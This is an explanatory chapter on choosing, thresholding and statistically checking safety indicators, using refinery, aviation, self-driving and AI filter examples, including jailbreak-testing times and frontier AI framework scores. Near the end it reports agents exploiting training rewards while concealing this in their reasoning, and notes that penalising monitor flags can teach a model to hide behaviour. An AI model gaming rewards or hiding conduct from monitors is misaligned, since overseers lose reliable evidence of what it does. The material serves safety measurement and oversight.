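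The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also relied on injury rates and concentrated its inspections on sites where they were high. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. The investigators called the focus on injury rates important but said it had reduced attention to rarer catastrophes. In effect, BP and OSHA were using evidence that daily work was unlikely to hurt people to support a different claim, that the plant was unlikely to explode.

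Overfilling, the first example on UKOPA's list, is close to what happened in the tower. A count of start-ups in which operators filled the tower above its permitted level would have concerned the right hazard, but it might not have prevented the explosion, because someone would also have had to act on it. According to EHS Today's *BP*, the company's own investigators blamed poor communication between levels of the company and found no adequate early warning system. Federal investigators also pointed to cost-cutting in the 1990s, CBS News reported.

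The school company could make the same mistake with complaints from teachers. Halving complaints about rude or muddled answers would improve the product, but the filter may still let through as many harmful requests as before.

### Six tests for a justification

A link to a claim does not by itself make an indicator worth having. Its written justification should cover six points.

| Test | What the justification should answer |
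|---|---|
| Relevance | Would the reading change if the claim became false, and would little else change it? |
| Warning time | Is the time between a breach and harm longer than people need to respond? |
| Sensitivity | How bad must the failure be before the indicator detects it? |
| Coverage | Which defeaters would it detect, and which would it miss? |
| Resistance to gaming | Could someone improve the reading without improving the safeguard? |
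| Cost | How much money, staff time and intrusion on users does it require? |

The tests for choosing an indicator often conflict. A sample of 400 harmful requests is large enough for a sensitive measurement, but reviewers may need six weeks to find that many, which is too slow if a new trick spreads through a school in three days. Checking 50 requests a week would be faster but would detect only a large failure.

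### Refusals, flags and time to defeat

Three obvious measures of an AI safeguard are the refusal rate, the number of flagged requests, and the time testers need to defeat it. The first two are candidate indicators for the claim that the school filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests.

The refusal rate takes almost no extra work to collect, since the company already logs refusals. Suppose the filter receives 100,000 requests in a term and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The figures in the table are invented.

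| Situation | Harmful requests | Harmful requests stopped | Ordinary requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops 97% | 1,000 | 970 | 495 | 1.47% |
| Filter stops 87% | 1,000 | 870 | 495 | 1.37% |
| Filter stops 87%, and pupils send twice as many harmful requests | 2,000 | 1,740 | 490 | 2.23% |

The claim is true in the first row and false in the other two, but the refusal rate falls slightly in one of the false cases and rises by half in the other, so no threshold could separate true from false. The company could also raise the rate by refusing more innocent chemistry questions. The refusal rate therefore fails on relevance, sensitivity and resistance to gaming. The same logs would be useful for a different claim, about how rarely the filter refuses ordinary requests, if reviewers first separate those requests from the harmful ones.

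The number of flagged requests has a worse problem, because a request that the monitor misses leaves no flag. The count also doesn't account for how much pupils use the system. If it rises from 300 to 600, pupils may have sent twice as many requests, one pupil may have repeated the same request all afternoon, or engineers may have set the monitor to flag more readily. Nobody can tell whether 600 is good or bad, or set a sensible threshold for the count. Staff who are tired of reading flags could also halve the number by changing a setting.

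The company could make flags more useful by planting known harmful requests in the traffic. If it plants 200 and the monitor flags 180, the monitor's detection rate on that set is 90%. This measure has a known exposure, the 200 planted requests, and a lower rate is clearly worse. The test is easy to repeat, but it covers only the kinds of request that staff thought to plant.

The time testers need to defeat a safeguard relates directly to a claim about determined attackers, such as the earlier claim that no tester finds a method that works on most harmful topics within 100 hours. It can give warning if testers find the method before users do. It is not very sensitive to change because there are few successful attacks to measure. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. If search times follow an exponential distribution,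 and leaving out testers who found nothing, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 12 to 99 hours. With only four results, a safeguard could become twice as easy to defeat without the change showing clearly.

A company can also game the indicator by hiring weaker testers or paying them less, which lengthens the measured time. Its justification therefore has to specify in advance the testers' skill, tools and rewards, and what counts as success.

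| Test | Refusal rate | Number of flagged requests | Time testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fails | Fails | Passes, for determined attackers |
| Warning time | Daily readings, but no clear warning | Daily readings, but no clear warning | Good, but only as often as tests take place |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Fails | Weak with few results |
| Coverage | Mixes two kinds of error | Only what the monitor notices | Only methods the testers know |
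| Resistance to gaming | Fails | Fails | Passes if the terms are fixed in advance |
| Cost | Very low | Low | High |

Only the time to defeat is usable as it stands, and it takes too many resources to measure every week. A company could add a leading measure that takes few resources by rerunning every known attack on each new version of the filter, and a lagging measure by sampling real requests to find those the filter missed. Even if each indicator passes, the set as a whole may not be sufficient.

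### Key risk and key control indicators

The indicators discussed so far test claims that are meant to hold all the time. Frontier AI developers also need claims that depend on how capable their next model turns out to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), a proposal from the non-profit SaferAI, uses two kinds of indicator for these claims. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work.

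An if-then rule links each risk indicator to a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the developer must show that the control indicator meets its own, and must pause development if it cannot. In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3, a grade of protection against theft of the model. The aim is to keep the chance of about $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year.

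In a safety case, the KRI threshold and the security requirement become one claim, which is false only if the model scores 60% or more while security is below level 3. Crossing the threshold is therefore not a breach in itself. A developer has to monitor both the score and the security level, because either a more capable model or a lapse in security could make the claim false.

The thresholds also depend on a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the developer will accept. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's score corresponds to a 20% yearly chance of a serious attack without safeguards and the tolerance is 1%. The safeguards must then stop at least 95% of such attacks. If the next model's score corresponds to 40%, they must stop at least 97.5%. Campos and colleagues observe that developers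 have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice they can often adjust only the model's capability. A developer whose safeguards can stop at most 95% of attacks would have to keep the model's unmitigated risk at 20% or less.

Campos and colleagues distinguish three types of control indicator. Containment indicators concern access to the model, including theft. Deployment indicators concern its use and are the most relevant to filters and refusal training. Assurance indicators are for models dangerous enough that the developer needs positive evidence of safety. One such indicator is the share of a neural network's components that researchers can explain to a set standard. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for risk outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.

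One of their suggested deployment indicators is the number of jailbroken interactions per month. This has the same faults as the number of flagged requests, because it doesn't account for how much the system is used and it omits undetected jailbreaks. Their alternative, a score on a fixed set of jailbreaks, is easier to interpret but becomes less representative as attackers invent new ones.

The hardest step is deriving a threshold from the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The framework structures the argument well, but much of the evidence the argument needs does not exist yet.

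### How company frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies against 65 criteria derived from SaferAI's framework. They assessed only the companies' published safety frameworks, as available in October 2025. They gave each criterion one of seven scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary practice, and combined the scores using weights. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, governance, and two others reviewed the results.

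Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18.5%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The table gives the scores for risk and control indicators, for basing each pair of thresholds on a model of how harm could occur, and for a policy of pausing development if safeguards fall short.

| Company | Overall | Risk indicators | Control indicators | Grounded pairs | Hold policy |
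|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 22% | 33% | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 24% | 38% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 17% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 15% | 6% | 25% | 25% |
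| Magic | 11% | 21% | 13% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 15% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 15% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The risk indicator column warrants some caution because, for ten of the companies, the published total does not equal the weighted sum of its three published parts. Naver's parts, for example, have a weighted sum of 4.5%, but its published total is 15%. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI do match their parts.

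Numerical thresholds were the weakest area. No company scored above 25% for quantifying its risk thresholds. For deployment safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 10% for numerical control thresholds, and the other ten companies scored zero. So hardly any published framework included a number for how well a filter or refusal training had to work, and an indicator for a learned safeguard would need that number.

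Companies also said little about checking that safeguards remain effective. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic's framework did contain something close to an indicator. For models under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 rules, the company had to "pre-specify empirical evidence" that the system was within the accepted risk range, and regularly review performance.

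These scores are judgements about documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its own framework. SaferAI staff wrote both the assessment and the framework it is based on, so a company that manages risk differently may look worse than it is. Small differences mean little on a scale that jumps from 10% to 25% to 50%. The finding that nearly all the companies lack numbers is more reliable than any company's rank.

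At least one framework has changed substantially since the assessment. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's 50% score for a hold policy therefore applies to a version no longer in force. OpenAI added its governance framework in May 2026, too late to be assessed.

### When the measure becomes the target

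When a number affects someone's budget or release date, they have a reason to improve it by the easiest route, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A team that must keep the filter's miss rate below 5% could improve the filter, or it could narrow the definition of a harmful request. Stelling and colleagues worry that a company could similarly improve the scores they give it by rewriting its framework and changing nothing else. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

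The other half of the objection applies even when nobody cheats. People measure what is easy to count, then spend the meeting discussing the results. HSE found that monitoring systems frequently overlook process safety because it is hard to know what to measure. OSHA's attention to injury rates had a similar effect.

Pairing the miss rate with the number of confirmed incidents makes gaming harder, because narrowing the definition of harm improves the first but doesn't change the second. A company can also keep part of the test set secret from the developers and have the counting done by people whose bonuses don't depend on the result. Campos and colleagues recommend independent auditors because risk management can quickly deteriorate into mere performance without regular independent checks. This safeguard depends on how independent the auditors are, however, and all 12 companies in the assessment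 scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Starting from defeaters is the better way to keep easily measured indicators from crowding out important ones, because the team lists what matters before it considers what it can measure. Some defeaters will have no usable measure. The team should mark these "not monitored" in the safety case and rely on scheduled human review, because that label is more useful to a reviewer than an unsuitable indicator such as the refusal rate.

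## Setting thresholds and updating the risk estimate

An indicator that passes all six tests still needs a threshold and an exposure. Teams often pick round numbers for these, so a breach doesn't show whether the risk is unacceptable. It is better to derive both from an agreed level of acceptable risk, then check how often chance alone would cause a breach or hide one.

### From a tolerable risk to a count

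In aviation, the accepted risk is usually stated as a target level of safety, the highest tolerable probability of an unwanted event per unit of operation. The example target for the taxiing aircraft is one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai convert this into an indicator with a threshold of one departure and an exposure of a million taxi operations. An operator that keeps its records in flight hours can convert the exposure to hours by multiplying the million by the average length of a taxi operation.

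Their bow tie covers a single context, a wet runway at dusk in low visibility. If 10% of taxi operations take place in that context, they reduce the exposure from a million operations to 100,000 and keep the threshold at one runway departure. This is more generous than it looks, because one departure in those 100,000 operations uses up the allowance for the whole million and leaves none for the other 900,000.

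A proportional share would be a tenth of a departure in 100,000 operations, the original rate of one in a million. A team may have good reason to give a dangerous context more than its proportional share. If it gives this context half of the total allowance, the limit becomes five departures per million operations there and about 0.56 per million elsewhere. Any division is arithmetically sound as long as the shares add up to no more than the total allowance.

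Narrow contexts also take longer to monitor. With a proportional share, the indicator reaches its full exposure only after a million operations on wet runways at dusk, and the operator has to run ten million operations in total to get that many.

### Why accident counts are weak

Even over a million operations, a count of accidents does not distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones very well. If departures occur independently and *m* are expected, the probability of seeing at most one is (1 + *m*)e^(−*m*).

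| True rate | Expected departures in a million operations | Chance of staying within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerable rate | 0.5 | 91% |
| Exactly the tolerable rate | 1 | 74% |
| Twice the tolerable rate | 2 | 41% |
| Five times the tolerable rate | 5 | 4% |

A system at twice the tolerable rate passes about 41% of the time, and a system exactly at the tolerable rate fails about 26% of the time. A threshold of zero would catch more unsafe systems, but a system exactly at the tolerable rate would fail 63% of the time.

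The indicator is also slow, since the operator has to wait for a million operations or two accidents, whichever comes first. It is still worth having, because a claim about accidents should be tested against the accidents that occur. To get information earlier, the operator has to count more frequent events, such as safeguard failures.

### Updating the estimate for one safeguard

In Denney and Pai's example, perception failover, the safeguard that disengages the neural network, passed 24 of 32 tests before launch. They represent its integrity with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters are the counts of successes and failures, so the distribution is Beta(24, 8). The mean is 24/32, or 0.75, and 95% of the probability lies between roughly 0.59 and 0.88.

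This is the prior, the estimate before any operational data. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator adds the new successes and failures to the old ones to get the posterior, the updated estimate. Suppose failover fails in 4 of the first 10 taxi operations in this context.

| Source | Successes | Failures | Mean integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | 24 | 8 | 0.75 |
| First 10 operations | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
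| Both together, Beta(30, 12) | 30 | 12 | 0.714 |

The estimate moves only part of the way towards the new result because the tests outnumber the operations. It is still uncertain, with a 95% probability of lying between about 0.57 and 0.84, a range that overlaps heavily with the earlier one. A safeguard whose integrity was still 0.75 would have about a 22% chance of failing four or more times in 10, so these results alone do not show that anything has changed.

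In the example, however, the operator has let the aircraft stray further before failover acts, to get more use out of the runway. Denney and Pai insist that the metric must not change with this setting. An operation still counts as a failure if failover acts later than the original requirement allowed, even if it acts exactly as the new setting specifies. If staff updated the definition of failure to match the new setting, the four failures would disappear from the record and the safety case would seem to be in order.

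Raw test counts don't work as the prior for a safeguard that has never failed a test. Thirty-two passes in 32 tests would give Beta(32, 0), which is not a valid distribution, and the simple ratio would put integrity at 100%. A common fix is to start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives Beta(33, 1), with a mean of about 97%. AI companies will often need a correction like this, because they tend to launch filters that have done well in tests.

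### False alarms and missed breaches

The threshold for perception failover comes from the same prior. Denney and Pai take the mean plus one standard deviation, about 0.825, and reason that at least eight successes in 10 operations would confirm the safeguard's performance. The indicator therefore allows at most two failures in 10, so four failures breach it.

A safeguard at the prior mean of 0.75 would fail 2.5 times in 10 on average, which is over the threshold, and would breach the indicator about 47% of the time. Even a safeguard that had improved to 0.825 would breach it about a quarter of the time. Staff who see an alarm from a healthy safeguard in nearly every other period will soon stop investigating. The indicator is fairly good at catching a serious failure, though, because a safeguard that works only half the time would avoid a breach in only about 5% of periods.

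Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more bad safeguards through. A longer exposure can reduce both errors at once.

| Rule | False alarm: safeguard works 75% of the time but breaches | Missed breach: safeguard works 50% of the time but passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 failures in 10 | 47% | 5% |
| At most 4 failures in 10 | 8% | 38% |
| At most 14 failures in 40 | 5% | 4% |

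The third rule is by far the best of these if the operator can wait for 40 operations. A team can work out such a table in a few minutes for any proposed indicator, and should do so before launch. The team has to specify two values of integrity, the one the safety case relies on and one so low that failing to detect it would be unacceptable. People are more likely to set the second value honestly before they have seen any results.

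If waiting for all 40 operations is dangerous, the operator can use two rules together. For example, five failures in the first 10 operations could trigger an immediate review, while the rule for 40 operations still applies. Each additional rule creates another chance of a false alarm, so the team should calculate the error rates for the combined rules.

### From the safeguard to the accident risk

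The operator also needs to know how a weaker safeguard changes the probability of an accident, so Denney and Pai put the updated figures back into the bow tie calculation. They start with a 5% chance that the markings are hidden, represented as Beta(10, 190). They infer that the markings were hidden in the four operations where failover failed, and count them as visible in the other six. This gives Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 6.67%.

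With both updates, the estimated probability of leaving the runway sideways rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. The risk ratio, which is the new estimate divided by the approved one, is 1.49. Both estimates fall in the same probability band of the aviation risk matrix, a grid of severity and probability bands, so the risk category remains "low" and a manager who looked only at the category would miss the 49% increase.

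On the path through hidden markings, the risk is proportional to how often the markings are hidden multiplied by how often failover fails. The first factor rises by 33% and the second by 14%, so most of the increase comes from the markings factor, which in this example was inferred rather than measured directly.

The other six operations count as successes for failover, even though it wasn't needed when the markings were visible. If the markings were hidden all ten times, the risk on this path rises by a factor of about 2.2. If they were hidden only four times, failover failed every time it was needed, and the factor is about 1.8. The published figures give about 1.5. The exact value matters little because the example illustrates a method, but an operator would want to record whether the markings were visible on each trip.

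Denney and Pai assume that the approved risk meets the target, but their baseline estimate for this context is 1.60 departures in 100,000, against a target of one. The baseline therefore already exceeds the target by 60%, and if this context had only a proportional share of the allowance, the baseline would be sixteen times the target. A risk ratio of 1 means only that the risk is no higher than it was at approval, which may still be above the target.

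### Practical drift

Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator, again to improve runway use, permits larger deviations from the centreline and lets emergency braking start later. They put the integrity of braking after this change at about 0.96, and the estimated risk rises to 24 in 100,000.

| Stage | Departures per 100,000 operations | Ratio to approved baseline | Ratio to target for this context | Risk category |
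|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.60 | 1 | 1.6 | Low |
| Failover acts later | 2.39 | 1.49 | 2.4 | Low |
| Braking also acts later | 24 | 15 | 24 | Medium |

Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, comparing the third row with the second. Relative to the approved baseline, the ratio is about 15. The baseline is the right comparison because nobody approved the intermediate state. Comparing each change only with the one before it would let an operator move far from the approved risk in steps that each look tolerable.

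If the estimate for the top event stayed the same, the figures imply that the braking failure rate rose from about 0.4% to 4%, which leaves integrity at 96%. Since the accident risk depends on the failure rate, this fall of less than four percentage points in integrity makes an accident ten times as likely.

These steps are an example of practical drift. Each change had an ordinary purpose and an obvious benefit. Even at the highest of the three risks, the aircraft would have about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without leaving the runway, compared with 98% at the approved risk. A clean record would therefore be likely either way, and staff could reasonably but wrongly take it as proof that the old limits had been too strict. Denney and Pai compare this drift to driving with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general.

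They propose recalculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line to the results. A rising line is a sign of drift even if every value is still in the same risk category. They also distinguish between practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, and changes in the environment, such as paint wearing off a runway. Either can produce the same risk ratio, but the separate indicators for events and safeguards show which one is responsible.

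A safeguard can also be missing from part of a system, and this can go unnoticed for the same reason as drift. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A measurement of how well the classifiers worked on customers' requests could have been accurate throughout that period. But their integrity was zero for the contractors' chats, and a risk estimate for all traffic should have included that share.

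### What failure-free operation can support

Operators of safe systems mostly have records with no accidents. The "rule of three" gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate from such a record. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* would get through *n* trials without a failure only about 5% of the time.

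Demonstrating the aircraft's target of one departure in a million therefore takes about three million operations without a departure. If one departure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. At 50,000 sessions a term, the school tutor would need 60 terms without a serious harm, or 20 years at three terms a year, to demonstrate its limit of one per million sessions. The method is impractical for very rare events but works for frequent ones. For example, 400 harmful requests with no misses would show that the filter's miss rate is below about 0.75%, well within its limit of 5%.

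Car makers have the same difficulty. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe.

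Engineers usually know something about a system before it enters service, and using that knowledge could reduce the mileage needed. But ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, and few people could justify its exact shape. When the data contain no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that shape. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few statements the assessor can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those statements.

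In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst case puts that 90% exactly at the goal, as bad as the statement permits. It puts the other 10% just above the limit the company wants to rule out, because a car barely over the limit is the hardest bad car to detect. For a record without failures, the calculation is then approximately:

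final odds = initial odds × e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

Here *n* is the number of miles, *p* is the limit and ε is the goal. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. To go from 90% to 95%, an assessor only needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

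The conservative method can thus require much less driving than the rule of three or much more, depending on what the assessor believed at the start. In the 69-million-mile case, the result depends mostly on the prior judgement, so a critic should spend most of their time on it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this judgement could be based on verifying relatively simple safety systems that do not use machine learning. A school tutor protected only by a learned filter and its own learned refusals has no comparable source of confidence. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about any stricter target.

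*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the worst-case prior depends on which measure the assessor wants, such as the average failure rate or the confidence that the rate is below a limit. A prior that is conservative for one of these may be optimistic for the other, so a team should repeat the calculation for each claim.

### When the model breaks

All these calculations assume that operation is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Suppose the 400 harmful requests, all of which the filter stopped, came from 20 pupils who each sent nearly the same request 20 times. If the filter treats the same wording the same way, the company has only 20 independent trials. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 14% instead of 0.75%, and the evidence no longer supports the claim that the filter stops 95% of harmful requests.

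*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who is not certain that trials are independent. As failure-free operation accumulates, this assessor's worst-case confidence first rises, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. A very long run without failures is likely if the system is excellent, but also if it is mediocre and conditions have been easy for a long time, and the second explanation fits better as the run gets longer. Because this is a worst-case result, it does not mean that long safe operation is a bad sign. But more of the same data cannot settle whether conditions have been unusually easy, so somebody has to check what the system encountered.

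Salako and Muhammad also show that a log should record the type of each failure. A filter can miss a harmful request or refuse an innocent one, and an assessor who knows only that an error occurred may reach an optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. In one of their comparisons, the analysis without failure types suggests that enough further success will restore confidence after a single failure. When failure types are included, no amount of further success will do so unless the assessor has evidence ruling out a classifier that makes only one kind of error.

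Attackers break the assumption of a constant failure rate, because they look for whatever works and repeat it. Suppose the school filter missed 300 of its first 10,000 harmful requests. A pupil then posts a trick, and the filter misses 50 of the next 100. The combined miss rate is only about 3.5%, below the threshold of 5%, although half of the latest harmful requests are getting through. A company that expects attackers should measure the miss rate over a recent window as well as over the whole period. A window of the last 100 harmful requests would show this change at once, but it would also give more false alarms.

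Updates also violate the assumption, and AI companies make them often. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. In the taxiing example, Beta(30, 12) combines 32 tests of the original failover with 10 operations of a loosened one. Combining them makes the loosened version look better than its own 10 operations do.

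### What to do with old evidence

After a change, a team can discount the old evidence, restart the count or measure risk relative to the earlier version. Discounting means giving each old result less weight than a new one. For the loosened failover, the weight makes a noticeable difference:

| Weight on each old test | Estimated integrity |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.71 |
| One half | 0.69 |
| One quarter | 0.67 |
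| None (restart) | 0.60 |

The weight given to earlier evidence should have a justification, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows one way to provide it. The paper's example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon adds very little evidence, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter evidence applies to summer at all.

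Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that stays the same while its surroundings change, and they leave software updates to future work. An AI company could not apply the figure of 120 to a retrained model. It would also find "no worse than before" harder to justify, since retraining can improve a filter on average and still weaken it against one kind of request.

Restarting avoids that question but leaves little data. Six successes in 10 operations are compatible with an integrity from about 26% to 88%. Estimating relative risk requires less knowledge of the absolute level, because an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. Denney and Pai see it as a step towards answering doubts about whether numbers for rare events are credible. However, a system can match its earlier risk and still miss its target, as their baseline shows.

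*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The pattern combines a comparison with the previous version, recent indicator readings within limits declared in advance, a formal change procedure, and a record of who approved the revised case. The comparison and the readings complement each other because the comparison can be ready before release and the readings show what happens afterwards.

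A company can make a different choice for each quantity. For the school tutor, it makes sense to restart the estimate of the filter's integrity after retraining, because staff can quickly run 2,000 test requests through the new version. How often pupils send harmful requests depends mostly on the pupils, so the old figures are still useful if they are given less weight. Relative risk is most helpful near the top of the argument, where the events have never happened and there is no count to restart.

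### Whether to put numbers on rare catastrophes

AI catastrophes, unlike runway departures, have no history from which to estimate their frequency, and people disagree about whether a number for them is useful. Supporters argue that an unquantified limit is hard to enforce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes six steps for converting evidence such as capability tests and incident reports into estimates of harm, with cyberattacks as the example. Decision makers could then set concrete thresholds and compare the estimates with them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also favours measurable probabilities, but adds that a threshold means little unless crossing it leads to a decision.

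The most serious objection is that analysts may not know which events to give probabilities to. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call this the central limitation of current risk analysis in *Dark Speculation*. They propose that some people write detailed catastrophic scenarios while others independently estimate the likelihood and damage, as an insurance underwriter would. There is also no agreement on what to compare such estimates with. Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI in a way that relates to actual harms.

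Anthropic describes its overall risk in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it rose by half or fifteenfold. Verbal estimates can also be hard to check. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its finding of "very low" catastrophic risk from models automating research. The reviewers could judge the argument but had no stated probability to test it against.

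METR separately reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and agreed with a rating of "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. By the rule of three, six weeks without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every two weeks. This is useful evidence against frequent incidents that would precede a catastrophe, but it is almost no evidence about a catastrophe expected once in a century.

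*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. It recommends the same for AI, but acknowledges that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. Until that changes, probability estimates are most credible for the lower-level claims in a safety case, where a company can count missed requests, failed shutdown drills or unauthorised connections. An estimate for the catastrophe itself is still worth making if it includes a range and states its assumptions, because it shows which assumption matters most, but it should not be the only basis for releasing a model.

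A developer that prefers to rate risk in words rather than numbers can still make its ratings testable. Before the reporting period starts, it could write down how many security incidents of a stated severity, over how many hours of agent operation, would raise its rating from "very low" to "low".

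## Responding to a breach and checking the indicators themselves

If a company hasn't decided in advance how to respond when a reading crosses its threshold, it will have to decide during the breach, perhaps a week before a release, when the easiest response is to explain the reading away.

### From a bad reading to a repair

The procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm the data, including the exposure and the model version, by a fixed deadline.
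2. Find the claim that the indicator tests and mark it as in doubt.
3. Trace the higher claims that depend on it and recalculate them.
4. Restrict operation if a higher claim no longer holds, or if nobody can tell by the deadline.
5. Find the cause.
6. Change the system, the safety case or the indicator, then watch for the same breach again.

Without the deadline in step 1, a team that must prove a breach before acting can keep checking indefinitely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A school company checking a termly miss rate could reasonably allow itself two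 days.

Step 3 needs some arithmetic. Suppose the school tutor answers 20% of the harmful requests that get past its filter, and a higher claim allows usable answers to at most 1.2% of all harmful requests. If the filter misses 5%, the most its own claim allows, the tutor answers 1% of all harmful requests. If the filter misses 5.5%, the claim about the filter is false, but the higher claim still holds because the tutor answers only 1.1%. If the filter misses 8%, the tutor answers 1.6% and both claims are false. But the 20% is an old measurement, and whatever is getting requests past the filter may also make the tutor more likely to answer them. Staff should measure it again on the new misses before they rely on the 1.1%.

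An operator can restrict a system without switching it off completely. For self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds to keeping cars out of certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. An AI company could limit the number of requests per account, remove a tool, require a person's approval for some actions or withdraw the model. Ratiu and colleagues add that the time available to respond depends on the size of the fleet as well as the increase in risk. For example, a fault that would hurt one pupil a year across 50 schools would hurt one about every five weeks across 500 schools.

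The repair depends on what caused the breach. If the filter has got worse, engineers retrain it. If pupils have started using a language the tests left out, the safety case contains a false assumption, and the company has to change the case as well as the filter. If reviewers marked innocent questions as harmful, the fault is in the indicator.

Some repairs damage the indicator. If developers lower a model's reward when it triggers a monitor in training, the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the flagged sample in training. This protects the monitor but leaves any reward for the misbehaviour in place, so developers have to remove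 the cause another way, such as by repairing the task that the model exploited.

### Moving a threshold after a breach

Changing the threshold is the easiest repair and the one that most needs its own justification, because after a breach everybody knows which value would make the problem disappear. Suppose the filter's miss rate has reached 6% and somebody proposes raising the limit from 5% to 7%. The tutor answers 20% of what gets past the filter, so a 7% miss rate would mean usable answers to 1.4% of harmful requests. That is over the higher limit of 1.2%, so the safety case cannot support the new threshold.

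The company could raise the threshold if something else in the calculation had changed. For example, if a new test shows that the tutor now answers only 15% of the requests that get past the filter, a 7% miss rate means the tutor answers 1.05% of the requests the filter should stop. The company could then rewrite the claim to require the filter to stop at least 93%. Frequent false alarms are also a legitimate complaint, but a longer exposure will often fix them without loosening the claim.

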